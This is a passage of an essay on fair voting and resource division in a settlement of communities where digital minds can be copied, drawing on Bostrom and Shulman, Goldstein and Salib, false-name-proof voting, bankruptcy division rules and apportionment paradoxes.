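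Assadi agrees that competition could lead to a world almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. His example is early farmers, who were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers but tended to win fights over territory because farming fed more people on the same land. He sees three ways to prevent such a future.

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
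- Strong coordination could achieve the same without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their own numbers, drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, with no outside authority.
- A strong advantage for defence would let a community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

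If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who puts the chance of no world government at 50 per cent, of no strong coordination in that case at 60 per cent, and of no defensive advantage if both are missing at 70 per cent should therefore put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21 per cent or more. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi does not defend any particular estimate. He argues that nobody can dismiss the possibility without being very confident about at least one of the three.

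The enforcer in a settlement resembles Assadi's world government. By stopping invasions, it also protects every community as the sea protected the Andamanese, so farmers could not have taken the hunter-gatherers' land under it. But Assadi adds that a world government only makes it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. UniGov has no rule about population size, so selection for growth would continue under it peacefully. The enforcer would also have to last, and Assadi observes that even a world government that survived a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

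### Walls, and what a share rule can do

A community can also take over by converting its neighbours' children, without having more of its own. Ramsahoye's article is mainly about this danger. It describes communities by their cultural integrity, which is how well they pass their way of life on to new members, and their permeability, which is how easily people and ideas cross their borders. In Ramsahoye's scheme, open borders combined with low integrity let one culture absorb all the others. Closed borders protect a culture but also trap its members and shut out moral criticism, an outcome the article calls meta-dystopian enclosure.

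Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the article's section on this "symmetry problem", argues that each defence against takeover risks causing enclosure, and each defence against enclosure risks allowing takeover. A workable middle ground depends on communities being able to keep out hostile influence selectively, and nobody knows if they can. Ramsahoye's preferred outcome is high integrity with open borders.

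This adds an obstacle to leaving, because neighbours who fear conversion may close their borders to newcomers. But the scheme does not take population size into account. A community of loyal copies has very high integrity and can keep its borders open, so it belongs in Ramsahoye's best category even when it holds 99 per cent of the population. Ramsahoye wants to contain expansionist cultures, and even to exclude them if defences fail, but proposes no limit on population and no rule for dividing resources.

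A share rule can partly prevent a takeover. In the three-community example, the per-head rule lets C grow to five-sixths of the population, whereas its inherited share supports only 400 members, or two-thirds of the population. The inherited share has a similar effect to Bostrom's change in incentives. C could still exceed 400 if its members earned wages from A and B or found a way to live on less. If upkeep fell a hundredfold, C's share could support 40,000 members, and A and B together would have half a per cent of the population but still have two-thirds of the resources.

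C's greater numbers then pose little threat to its neighbours' resources, as long as the enforcer upholds the shares and C cannot outvote the other communities. The arrangement is weakest on freedom to leave, because C's members would be far poorer than people in A and B and would have good reason to move there, whatever they thought of C's way of life. If A admits them, its own members each have less, unless the newcomers bring resources with them. If A refuses, as Nozick's framework allows, people in C have a right to leave but may have nowhere to go.

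## What becomes of equal votes when voters can be copied?

The inherited share protects A and B only while C cannot vote to abolish it, and copying is a quick way to get votes. Suppose a settlement of 1,000 members decides everything by simple majority. A faction of 400 wants more resources for itself, and the other 600 oppose this. If members of the faction make 201 copies of themselves, and each copy votes as its original does, the faction wins by 601 to 600.

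A faction of m people among N voters needs N − 2m + 1 copies to win. One person who disagrees with all 999 others needs 999 copies, or ten rounds of doubling. The copies need to run only on the day of the vote. At the upkeep in the three-community example, 0.1 units a year per mind, the 201 copies that a faction of 400 needs to outvote the other 600 would use less than 0.06 units that day, and the vote could decide what happens to 120 units a year. The 600 could defend themselves by making copies too, but then the side that can obtain more hardware wins.

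Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, also expect that whoever could buy the most computing power would get the most votes. Their essay argues that markets and democracy are the best institutions for governing the far future. They think markets can absorb AI agents without fundamental change, but that democracy could break unless its rules change, because AI voters could reproduce cheaply.

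One argument for democracy is that a leader who needs the support of half the population cannot afford to bribe so many people individually, and instead spends on roads, schools and research, which benefit everyone. If a few owners of hardware control most of the votes, bribing them is cheaper. Democracy also makes promises believable. When a revolt threatens, a rich elite may offer to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to break this promise once the danger has passed. If the poor get the vote, they can keep taxes on the rich high, unless the elite can buy a majority at the next election. Losing parties accept defeat because they expect to win some later election. They can hardly expect this if the winners can vote themselves the money for more copies.

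Because of this arithmetic, Bostrom and Shulman think a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate copying. Both options require the society to decide how many voters there are.

### What counts as one voter?

Two computers running the same emulation with exactly the same inputs could count as two voters or one. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, even if the experiences are identical. That would be a reason to care twice as much about what happens to the pair, but it does not settle how many votes they should have. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly. The law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self.

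Whether each copy should have an equal vote depends partly on what votes are for. If people need votes to protect their interests, a copy has as strong a claim as anyone, because a bad law can harm it separately from the original. If the purpose is to pool people's judgement, an exact copy adds nothing. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, which Goldstein and Salib mention, a larger electorate is more reliable if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently. When each of 101 independent voters is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But 101 exact copies of one such voter are right only 60 per cent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes.

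Copies that have lived apart for a while fall somewhere between one voter and two. After ten years they may have different jobs, friends and opinions, but a settlement would struggle to say when they became separate voters.

A mind that runs ten times as fast as a human presents another difficulty. If elections take place every four years, it lives through forty years between them, so each government affects far more of its life. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. But if votes were allotted by subjective time, people could buy more of them by buying hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice as much hardware, so votes would be roughly proportional to hardware.

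Counting minds regardless of their speed is no safer. Hardware that can run one mind all year could instead run a thousand copies in turn, each for less than nine hours. Apart from storage, a thousand voters would then need no more hardware than one. The settlement could require each voter to run for some minimum time, but anyone who could pay for more running time could still get more votes.

A cautious mind might also run on three computers to survive if one breaks down. According to Bostrom and Shulman, this could triple the amount of experience, but it seems absurd to give someone three votes for keeping backups. While the computers stay synchronized, they always reach the same decision, which suggests treating them as one voter. But the mind could let them diverge shortly before an election and register as three voters.

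A settlement can choose one unit for votes and another for welfare. People with enough hardware can produce more of whichever unit it chooses for votes.

### Changing what a copy's vote is worth

Several remedies change how much copies' votes count and do not rely on stopping people from making copies. The table shows the result under each rule after the faction has made its 201 copies.

| Rule | Faction | Opponents |
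|---|---|---|
| Every mind has one vote | 601 | 600 |
| Original and copies divide one vote | 400 | 600 |
| Copies wait eighteen years to vote | 400, later 601 | 600 |
| Copies get random opinions | about 500 | about 700 |
| Copies together have at most a tenth of all votes | 511 | 600 |
| Illegally made copies have no vote | 400 | 600 |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. This applies the inherited share to votes, and it completely removes the gain in voting power from copying. But it disadvantages the copies. If someone makes 99 copies, each of the hundred has a hundredth of a vote, though all must obey the same laws as a neighbour with a full vote. They would still share that one vote after a few centuries, when they may disagree about everything.

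It also matters whose vote the settlement divides. If it divides the original person's vote, an enemy can make that vote almost worthless by stealing a recording of her mind and running a thousand copies. If it divides the vote of whoever ordered the copies, this attack fails, but copies made by a company have no votes at all, since the company has none to share. If the other copies inherit a dead copy's share, each has a motive to get rid of the rest, but if the share lapses, their combined vote gradually disappears.

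A waiting period has a human precedent, since children cannot vote until they grow up. It makes overnight copying useless and gives opponents time to react. Keeping 201 copies running for eighteen years would take about 360 units, more than 6,000 times as much as a single day. But if the copies earn their own living, the faction pays nothing and wins after eighteen years. The settlement must also decide whether to count calendar years or the years a mind experiences. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human experiences eighteen years in less than a week, and it would experience a wait of eighteen calendar years as 18,000 years.

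Another idea is to give less weight to voters who resemble one another. One formula gives k voters a combined weight of k / (1 + (k − 1)s), where s measures their similarity, from 0 for people with nothing in common to 1 for exact copies. Then 201 exact copies count as one voter, and 201 voters with a similarity of one half count as about two. The faction can get around this by giving its copies different memories, tastes and opinions on everything except the matter in dispute. If the copies then look no more alike than other members do, with s at 0.01 on both sides, the faction still wins, by 85.86 to 85.84.

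The formula also penalizes honest agreement, which is much of what holds a community together. Members of a monastery resemble one another far more than the inhabitants of a large city do, so they would lose most of their votes even though they had copied no one.

Goldstein and Salib suggest changing the new voters instead, by legally requiring random variation in ideology whenever AIs reproduce. If copies' opinions were completely random, half of the copies would on average vote against their maker, and copying would gain nothing. If 60 per cent still agreed with their maker, the faction could expect to win with a little over 1,000 copies instead of 201. But an authority that assigns opinions to new voters comes close to deciding the vote itself. A community that copies its members to preserve its way of life would be especially unlikely to accept such a requirement.

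Goldstein and Salib also consider limiting AIs to a fixed fraction of the total vote. Limiting copies to one tenth would stop the faction of 400, but a faction of 460 could still win by 571 to 540, because a small bloc can decide a close contest. Another of their suggestions is to exclude AIs designed to do a particular human's bidding. This would not stop the faction, because its copies sincerely hold the same opinions as their originals and vote accordingly.

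Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to discourage people from making them. A faction could then not win elections by making illegal copies, provided that the enforcer can tell them from legal ones. But the penalty falls on minds that broke no law, and it does not deter an owner who wants cheap labour rather than votes. Such an owner may even prefer workers who cannot vote. Whoever decides which copies are legal also has great power over elections, and a majority could license its own copies and refuse its opponents'.

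Punishing the maker of an illegal copy is fairer, but some makers may be willing to suffer for their cause. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when minds are ready to sacrifice themselves for a group, sanctions should target the group's goals or whoever created those minds. The settlement could, for example, cancel one of the group's votes for every illegal copy, though it could hardly do so while keeping the ballot secret.

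Votes could also go to communities instead of individuals. Goldstein and Salib point to the United States Senate, where every state has two seats whatever its population, as an example of voting rules that protect minorities. Copying would then give C no extra weight against A and B, but a group within C could still use copying to take control of C's vote. If C has 400 members and decides by majority how to vote, a minority of 150 needs only 101 copies. C could also split into several communities to get more votes, just as it could to get more resources.

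### False names and real copies

Computer scientists face a similar problem with fake accounts. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied computer networks without central control. Such networks often guard against faulty or hostile machines by giving the same task to several machines. This protection fails if one machine can appear under many names, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. He argued that without a central authority to vouch that each name belongs to a different participant, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

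The network could require participants to solve a difficult puzzle for each name they use, but someone with ten times the resources of the weakest participant can then pass as ten participants. The network must also test all names at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles for its names in turn, much as one computer could run a thousand voters for a few hours each. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because if three signatures are enough, three conspirators can admit as many false names as they like.

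An enforcer that could identify everyone would solve Douceur's problem, where one participant uses many false names, but it would not stop the faction, whose 201 copies are 201 minds. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes an election that checks just enough voters on the winning side to outnumber the losing side. With 601 votes against 600, this means checking all 601 of the faction's voters, and all of them would be genuine.

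Conitzer and Yokoo also describe a test based on social ties. A user can easily link fake accounts to one another, but has trouble getting strangers to link to them. Election organisers can therefore refuse accounts that connect to the rest of the network only through one or a few people. Copies who know only one another and their originals would fail this test. A community that keeps apart from its neighbours might fail too, although a settlement is supposed to protect such communities.

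A voting rule that needed no identity checks would avoid these difficulties. It would have to be false-name-proof, meaning that nobody ever gains by voting under several names. The term comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that work well even when participants act strategically. A false-name-proof rule would also deal with copies, because an extra vote affects the count in the same way whether it comes from a fake name or a real mind.

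Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since anyone can win by casting enough votes. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that the best false-name-proof rule for two options is to adopt an option if everyone who votes supports it, and otherwise to toss a coin. One vote for A wins if nobody votes for B and forces a coin toss if anyone does, so casting more votes for A changes nothing. But if 100 people want A and one wants B, A wins only half the time. With more than two options, the best such rule is to draw two at random and apply the same procedure to them.

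*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves a similar result that fits the faction more closely, because it considers only people who cast the same vote repeatedly. Suppose a second voter with the same preferences joins the first and votes the same way. If the rule is false-name-proof, the new outcome can't be better for the first voter, or she could have gained by casting the extra vote herself. If the rule also never makes people worse off for voting, the new outcome can't be worse for the second voter. Since both have the same preferences, the outcome must stay the same. Under a rule with both properties, the outcome therefore can't depend on how many people hold an opinion, as long as at least one person does.

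Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that, when voters may have any preferences at all, no rule can meet three requirements without using chance: being false-name-proof, never punishing voting and treating all options alike. Such a rule would also have to treat all voters alike. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, a rule that treats both the voters and the options alike can choose between them only by chance.

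These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose instead that each extra vote costs a voter a fraction c of what winning is worth to them. When both sides have votes, their rule gives the leading option a chance of 1/2 + c × (its margin in votes), capped at 1. An extra vote then raises a side's chances by at most c, so nobody gains by paying for one. If c is 0.1, any option that leads by five votes or more is certain to win. Large electorates rarely produce margins smaller than that, so the rule nearly always picks the majority's choice.

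In the example, this rule protects the 600 only if members of the faction pay for their copies separately. If they share the cost, each of the 400 can pay a small part of the price of an extra vote that benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer derive a second rule that is safe against such groups, but under it the margin has much less effect on the result. By their formula, with c still at 0.1, the 600 would win only about 54 per cent of the time. Copies who earn more than their upkeep may cost the faction nothing, in which case the rule again amounts to a coin toss.

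### Rules that a majority cannot change

A unanimity rule still works when voters can be copied. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe an earlier result for elections that decide several proposals at once, when nobody's opinion of one proposal depends on whether another passes. Two rules are then false-name-proof and treat all proposals alike. One adopts a proposal if at least one voter supports it, which would let anyone pass any proposal. The other adopts a proposal only if every voter supports it, which is a familiar, if extreme, way to protect a constitution.

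Requiring a large majority to change the inherited share does not stop a faction that can copy its members. A faction of 400 facing 600 opponents needs 800 copies to outvote them by two to one. It needs 5,000 to get 90 per cent of the vote, which takes less than four rounds of doubling. If the change requires everyone's consent, no number of copies will help, but a single member can also block a change that would benefit all the others.

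Goldstein and Salib likewise expect that many rules against vote copying would have to be constitutional, so that ordinary majorities could not change them. They compare this with the American Bill of Rights. They also think everyone should want such rules if gaming the vote is expensive, its outcome is uncertain and the contest could destroy what democracy provides. This seems right at first, when no community knows which will be best at copying. Once one community can copy much more cheaply than the others, the outcome is no longer very uncertain, and that community has less reason to agree to the rules.

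Shulman and Bostrom mention the more radical possibility of creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold the arrangement. This would use the faction's own method to defend the settlement. But someone would have to choose what these minds want, and a mistake would be very hard to correct by voting. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with designing new minds to consent. They note that people accept teaching children to respect existing institutions, but would be much less comfortable with genetically engineering them to do so.

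### Is it unfair to give copies less than a full vote?

Most of these remedies reduce the votes of some minds because of how they came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles against unfair treatment of digital minds. Under both, beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination covers cases where one being runs on a brain and the other on a computer, and the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination covers cases where they came into existence in different ways.

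A copy begins with the same functionality and experience as its original, so the second principle gives them equal status. A waiting period seems to conflict with this, because the original can vote while the copy cannot. Dividing the original's vote between them treats the two alike, but each then has a smaller vote than neighbours who have not copied themselves.

Shulman and Bostrom reply with a thought experiment about humans. If people could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most clones. If humans would accept such limits on themselves, imposing them on digital minds need not be discrimination. Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment, and that overriding practical reasons can justify a legal difference.

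This reply justifies restricting people who make copies better than it justifies restricting the copies themselves. The people who accept the limits in the thought experiment have full votes and are deciding whether to make clones. Someone who woke up as one of a hundred clones might well object to having a hundredth of a vote because of another person's decision. Bostrom and Shulman think the most important function of these principles is to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste, and a large group with almost no votes would be in danger of becoming one. Limits on making copies avoid this problem because they restrict people who already exist and can vote on them.

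If C grew by having six children per couple, and parents had to share their votes with their children, each member would have a twenty-seventh of a vote after three generations, and hardly anyone would think that fair. Goldstein and Salib argue for treating human reproduction differently from copying because it is expensive and because parents have little control over their children's detailed political opinions, but both are differences of degree. A community whose children nearly all stay and vote as their parents do also gains power by reproducing, although this takes generations, while copying could take an afternoon.

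A settlement would therefore respect the second principle better if its rule applied the same limits to anyone who quickly creates new voters and largely determines their opinions, by whatever method, instead of singling out copying. A limit on the total vote of all digital minds is much harder to defend, because it also takes votes from those who have never copied themselves.

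## If every community gets the same share, does it pay to split?

Giving every community an equal share removes the reward for copying but creates a reward for splitting. With n communities, each gets 1/n of the total. If one splits into k, there are n + k − 1 in all, and its parts together get k/(n + k − 1). With ten communities, splitting into two raises a community's combined share from 10 per cent to 2/11, or 18.2 per cent, while the other nine drop from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent each. Splitting into nine would give its parts half of the total.

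If all ten communities split in two, each pair still gets 10 per cent in total, but has to pay for two governments, court systems and school systems instead of one. But a community that stays whole while the other nine split gets only 1/19, or 5.3 per cent.

Splitting can waste most of the resources. Suppose running a separate community takes 0.1 per cent of total resources each year, and each of the ten original groups keeps splitting as long as one more part brings in more than it uses. Each group stops at 90 parts, making 900 communities, and running them takes 90 per cent of all resources. If each community needed only a tenth as much, the groups would create ten times as many, provided they had enough members, and running them would still take 90 per cent.

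If any single person can found a community, splitting can continue until every community has one member. Equal shares per community are then equal shares per person, so copying minds again becomes a way to gain a larger share of resources.

### Weighting communities by population

A settlement might use a compromise between the per-head and per-community rules. Suppose each community receives resources in proportion to a weight f(p) that depends only on its present population p. The per-head rule is f(p) = p, the per-community rule is f(p) = 1, and f(p) = √p lies in between.

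When a community of a + b members splits into communities of a and b, its members' combined weight changes from f(a + b) to f(a) + f(b), and nobody else's weight changes. Splitting therefore increases their combined share if f(a) + f(b) is greater than f(a + b), and merging increases it if f(a) + f(b) is less. To remove both incentives, f(a + b) must equal f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Then f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 2f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1) = 3f(1), and in general f(p) = cp, where c = f(1) is a constant. Only the per-head rule meets this condition.

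The per-head rule gives a growing community a larger share. Preventing this would require a community's weight to stay the same at every size, so f(2) would equal f(1). But neutrality to splitting requires f(2) to be twice f(1). Both can be true only if f(1) is zero and nobody gets anything. So no rule of this kind, based only on present headcounts, is neutral to splitting, merging and growth together.

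The table applies several weights to the earlier example at year twenty, when C has 400 members and A and B have 100 each.

| Weight of a community | C's share if whole | In four equal parts | In eight equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 80% |
| √p | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 100 + p | 56% | 67% | 75% |
| p | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| p² | 89% | 67% | 50% |

The compromises in the second and third rows reduce the gain from splitting but do not remove it. Under the p² rule, a community loses weight by splitting, but A and B could double their combined weight by merging.

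The proof doesn't apply to an inherited share, because the share depends on history instead of present population. A group therefore keeps what it had when it splits, merges or grows. But the enforcer has to record which community came from which, since two communities that look alike today may have very different entitlements.

### The same problem among creditors

Weights are only one way to divide something, and economists have studied whether more complicated rules avoid the difficulty. They do this with claims problems, where several people claim parts of an amount that is too small to satisfy them all. The standard example is a bankrupt firm with many creditors. The proportional rule, one of many, pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim.

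De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, shows how a creditor can exploit the Talmudic rule for dividing a bankrupt firm's assets. When the firm has less than half of what it owes, this rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half of their claim. If four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 and the firm has 400, they receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor is a bank that transfers claims of 200 to each of two subsidiaries, each subsidiary receives 87.5, so the bank gets 175 instead of 125. When the firm has more than half of what it owes, creditors can gain by merging their claims instead. With 700 to share, the two smallest creditors get about 167 between them if they claim separately and 200 if they merge.

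De Frutos proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which no group can gain by splitting or merging. The argument applies to a settlement if we treat each community's headcount as its claim. Suppose all 600 people in the example leave their communities and claim as individuals. De Frutos shows that a rule with this property must treat equal claims equally, so each person gets 1/600 of the total. Under such a rule, splitting never changes what a group receives, so the 400 people in C must have had 400/600 before they separated. This covers every rule that takes headcounts as claims, however complicated.

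The result rests on assumptions that researchers have gradually relaxed:

- In the first version, O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982), creditors with equal claims get equal amounts, awards vary continuously with claims at one point at least, and a creditor who claims nothing does not affect anyone else's award.
- De Frutos drops all three conditions. She still requires the rule to pay out the whole amount, never to make an award negative, and to work for any finite number of creditors.
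- Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, need only three potential claimants. They replace the ban on negative awards with a weaker limit on how wildly awards can vary, and show that it is enough to rule out gains from splits into two and mergers of two.
- Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, consider only merging and splitting by identical claimants. The proportional rule is still the only safe one if claims are positive rational numbers, as headcounts are.

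Most of this work also assumes that any group of claimants can coordinate. *Coalitional Manipulation on Communication Network* covers the case where only claimants connected by a network can. Ju and colleagues say their results extend to such restrictions, so poor communication between communities would not let a settlement avoid those results.

It is more useful to drop the assumption that a new claimant can take any name. De Frutos gives the example of a rule that pays everything to the lowest-numbered creditor. If creditors 2, 3 and 4 are present, creditor 3 can put half of her claim under the name of creditor 1 and take the whole sum. An enforcer that recorded where each claimant came from could prevent this.

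Inherited shares are consistent with the theorem, which requires awards to be proportional to claims but does not specify what counts as a claim. People can increase their claim by having children or making copies if it is a headcount, but not if it is an entitlement fixed at the start.

Ju and colleagues also consider a fixed list of at least three claimants, who can shift claims among themselves but cannot add new claimants. No group can gain from such shifts under equal division or any fixed mixture of equal and proportional division. A settlement that closed its list of communities could therefore give them equal shares indefinitely, even if members moved between them, but anyone who wanted to found a new community would get nothing for it.

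### Bargaining instead of a rule

Communities may have to negotiate the first division, and the number of parties matters there too. A common model, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division that maximizes the product of everyone's gains from agreeing. When two parties divide a sum of money, value each unit equally and get nothing if they disagree, each receives half. If one of them splits into two parties that negotiate separately, the product of the three gains is largest when each party gets a third, so the two new parties together get two-thirds. The formula for equal shares gives the same answer when n and k are both 2.

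In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi described the reverse case, known as the joint-bargaining paradox. If two of three bargainers join forces, their combined share falls from two-thirds to a half, although most people expect unity to make them stronger. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, cites Chae and Heidhues's explanation that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders.

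The paradox depends on what the parties can do alone. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues find that forming a coalition does not pay in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but can pay in other situations. Communities that could live well without a settlement might therefore gain by negotiating together.

Whether splitting pays also depends on whether a group acts as a single bargainer. In an example from Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, three people divide a sum of money, and two of them value each extra unit less than the one before. These two get half of the money between them if they bargain separately, but only a third if one person represents both. Imai and Watanabe had earlier shown that joining makes no difference when people value every unit equally and can still act individually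 after joining. When people don't value every unit equally, a pair can even gain by joining. A contract on how to divide their takings can make one of them a tougher negotiator and raise their combined share to two-thirds.

Another remedy is to give larger groups more say. Vidal-Puga makes a group's chance of having its proposal put to the others proportional to its size. In one three-player example, two of the players get 43.8 per cent of the total if they bargain separately. If they join, they get 43.4 per cent when every group has the same chance to propose, but 45.0 per cent when the chances are proportional to group size. In the published version (2012), Vidal-Puga shows that this rule removes the paradox for all convex games, in which a player adds more to a group the larger it already is.

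This protects groups that stay together, but it rewards growth again, since a community could improve its chances by copying its members before the talks. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with p members is proportional to p^α, where α is zero or more. If a group splits into k equal parts, their combined power is k^(1−α) times the original group's. Splitting therefore increases power when α is less than 1 and reduces it when α is greater than 1. When α is 1, splitting makes no difference, but power is proportional to headcount.

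In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups bargaining over a fixed surplus. They find that a group's size has no effect on its total share, but that a group does better if it needs a larger majority of its own members to approve a deal. A community can therefore strengthen its position by raising the majority it requires, without splitting or growing.

### Why give communities equal shares at all?

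The main reason to give every community the same share is to protect small ways of life. Under the per-head rule, a monastery of 40 in a settlement of 10,000 people would get 0.4 per cent of the resources, and about half that if the rest of the population doubled. Yet some of its costs, such as running a court or a school that teaches its own language, hardly depend on how many members it has.

Supporters of the per-head rule can reply that two groups with equal total claims should receive equal total amounts, so four communities of 100 should get as much as one community of 400. Ju and colleagues call this principle equal treatment of equal groups. They prove that it leads to the proportional rule if there are at least six potential claimants and the rule meets some basic conditions. The most important condition is consistency, which requires that if some claimants leave with their awards,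 applying the rule again to the remaining claimants doesn't change what they get.

Someone who wants equal shares for communities has to reject the principle and hold that a way of life matters apart from the number of people who follow it. This is a reasonable view, but it supports a share for each distinct way of life, so it doesn't justify giving C four shares for a single way of life.

People also split for honest reasons. Nozick expected some communities to divide, and a minority that can leave with enough resources to live on need not accept whatever the majority decides. But equal shares make leaving attractive even to people with only a mild complaint. Suppose 20 of C's original 100 members quarrel with the rest and found a fourth community. Each of the four communities now gets 30 units. The leavers have 1.5 units each instead of 0.4, while members of A and B drop from 0.4 to 0.3.

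### Making a split unprofitable

A minimum size would stop people from founding communities of one or two. If each community needs at least 100 members, C can split into at most four when it has 400. But by splitting, a community can then get one share for every full hundred members, much as Jefferson's method of apportioning seats ignores fractions, so growth again brings more resources. If C doubles to 800 members and splits into eight, it gets 96 of the 120 units. The monastery of 40 gets nothing unless it merges with others. A lower minimum protects more small groups but permits more splits.

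The settlement could instead require consent for every new community. If existing communities decide, each has a reason to refuse even an honest request, because adding an eleventh community to ten would reduce each existing community's income by one-eleventh. If the parent community decides, it can stop dissenters from leaving to form their own. The enforcer has no share to protect, so it could be more impartial, but it would still need some way to tell honest splits from those made to gain a larger share.

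The enforcer might ask whether the new community really differs from the old one. But C's members could adopt four flags, calendars and dialects while still agreeing about everything that matters to them. The identity checks that defeat Sybil attacks wouldn't detect this, since all the members are real. Real differences can also look trivial to outsiders. The Amish separated from other Anabaptists in the 1690s partly over how strictly to shun people whom the church had expelled. Such a test would also encourage communities to exaggerate their differences, and it would make the enforcer a judge of which ways of life count.

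A ban on payments between the parts would stop some schemes. In an example from Ju and colleagues, three creditors claim 1, 3 and 3 from a firm that has 6. Under the rule, each receives the same amount, up to the size of their claim, so they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of her claim to the first, all three get 2, and the first two together get 4 instead of 3.5. But the second creditor now gets 2 instead of 2.5, so she will agree only if the first pays her. C's split into four equal parts needs no such payment, because every member gains directly.

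Dividing the parent's share among its successors removes the gain from splitting, and nobody has to judge motives. The settlement would still have to decide how to divide the share. If each successor got half, ten dissenters could leave a community of 100 with half of its resources. If the division were proportional to headcount on the day of the split, a faction could enlarge its portion by copying itself first. Twenty of C's 100 members could grow to 80 and leave with half of its 40 units instead of a fifth. To prevent this, each founding member's portion would have to pass to that member's own copies and children. The twenty would then leave with 8 units, however many copies they had made.

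This is the best of the countermeasures, but it leaves small groups with less per person. Suppose every community must spend 2 units a year on its institutions. Before the split, C has 38 units left for its 100 members, or 0.38 each. After it, the twenty leavers have 6 units left, or 0.3 each. A group of five would have only 2 units and would spend them all on its institutions.

The settlement could first give every community enough to run its basic institutions, then divide the rest by inherited share. A grant of 2 units would let the group of five leave without losing everything to overheads, and nobody could profit from a sham split as long as the grant did not exceed what the institutions actually needed. But some communities, especially digital ones, might need far less than 2 units and could keep splitting to collect the difference. The enforcer would therefore have to know how much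 each community actually needed. Even honest splits would leave less for everyone else, and sixty communities would use up all 120 units, so the settlement would also need to limit how many communities it funded.

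## Which allocation rules stay consistent as groups grow, shrink and join?

In the examples so far, an enforcer could divide resources as finely as it liked. Council seats must be assigned whole, so no community can hold 4.29 of them. Apportionment, the division of a whole number of such items in proportion to population, therefore involves rounding. A community can lose a seat through rounding even when its own population has not changed.

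A community's quota is its exact proportional share of the seats, calculated by multiplying the number of seats by its fraction of the total population. In 1792 Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, proposed allocating seats in the House of Representatives by what is now usually called the largest-remainder method. Each state first gets its quota rounded down. The remaining seats go, one each, to the states whose quotas have the largest fractional parts.

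Suppose three communities have 6,000, 6,000 and 2,000 members, and their council grows from ten seats to eleven.

| Members | Quota of 10 seats | Seats | Quota of 11 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| 6,000 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.71 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |

Rounding down fills nine seats whether the council has ten or eleven. In the council of ten, the last seat goes to the smallest community, whose fraction of 0.43 is the largest. The eleventh seat adds 0.43 to each large community's quota but only 0.14 to the small one's. The large communities now have the largest fractions and get both remaining seats, so enlarging the council reduces the smallest community from two seats to one.

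*In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) reports that after the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the US Census Office applied Hamilton's method to every House size from 275 to 350 and found that Alabama would lose a seat if the House grew from 299 to 300. *Political Calculus* (SIAM News, 2001) reports that Alabama would have dropped from eight seats to seven, while Texas and Illinois gained. The effect, now known as the Alabama paradox, appeared again in 1900 with Colorado and Maine.

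### Losing a seat to a slower-growing neighbour

Even when the number of seats is fixed, Hamilton's method can move a seat from a faster-growing state to a slower-growing one, which is called the population paradox. In 1900, Virginia had 1,854,184 people and Maine had 694,466. Over the following year, Virginia grew by 19,767 people (1.07 per cent) and Maine by 4,649 (0.67 per cent), yet Gölz and colleagues report that Hamilton's method would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

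This can happen because a third group's growth affects everyone's quota. In the next example, the largest remainder method divides ten seats among communities X, Y and Z. X then grows slightly, Y stays the same size and Z grows by almost 9 per cent.

| Community | Members before | Quota | Seats | Members after | Quota | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 450 | 4.50 | 5 | 455 | 4.38 | 4 |
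| Y | 145 | 1.45 | 1 | 145 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Z | 405 | 4.05 | 4 | 440 | 4.23 | 4 |

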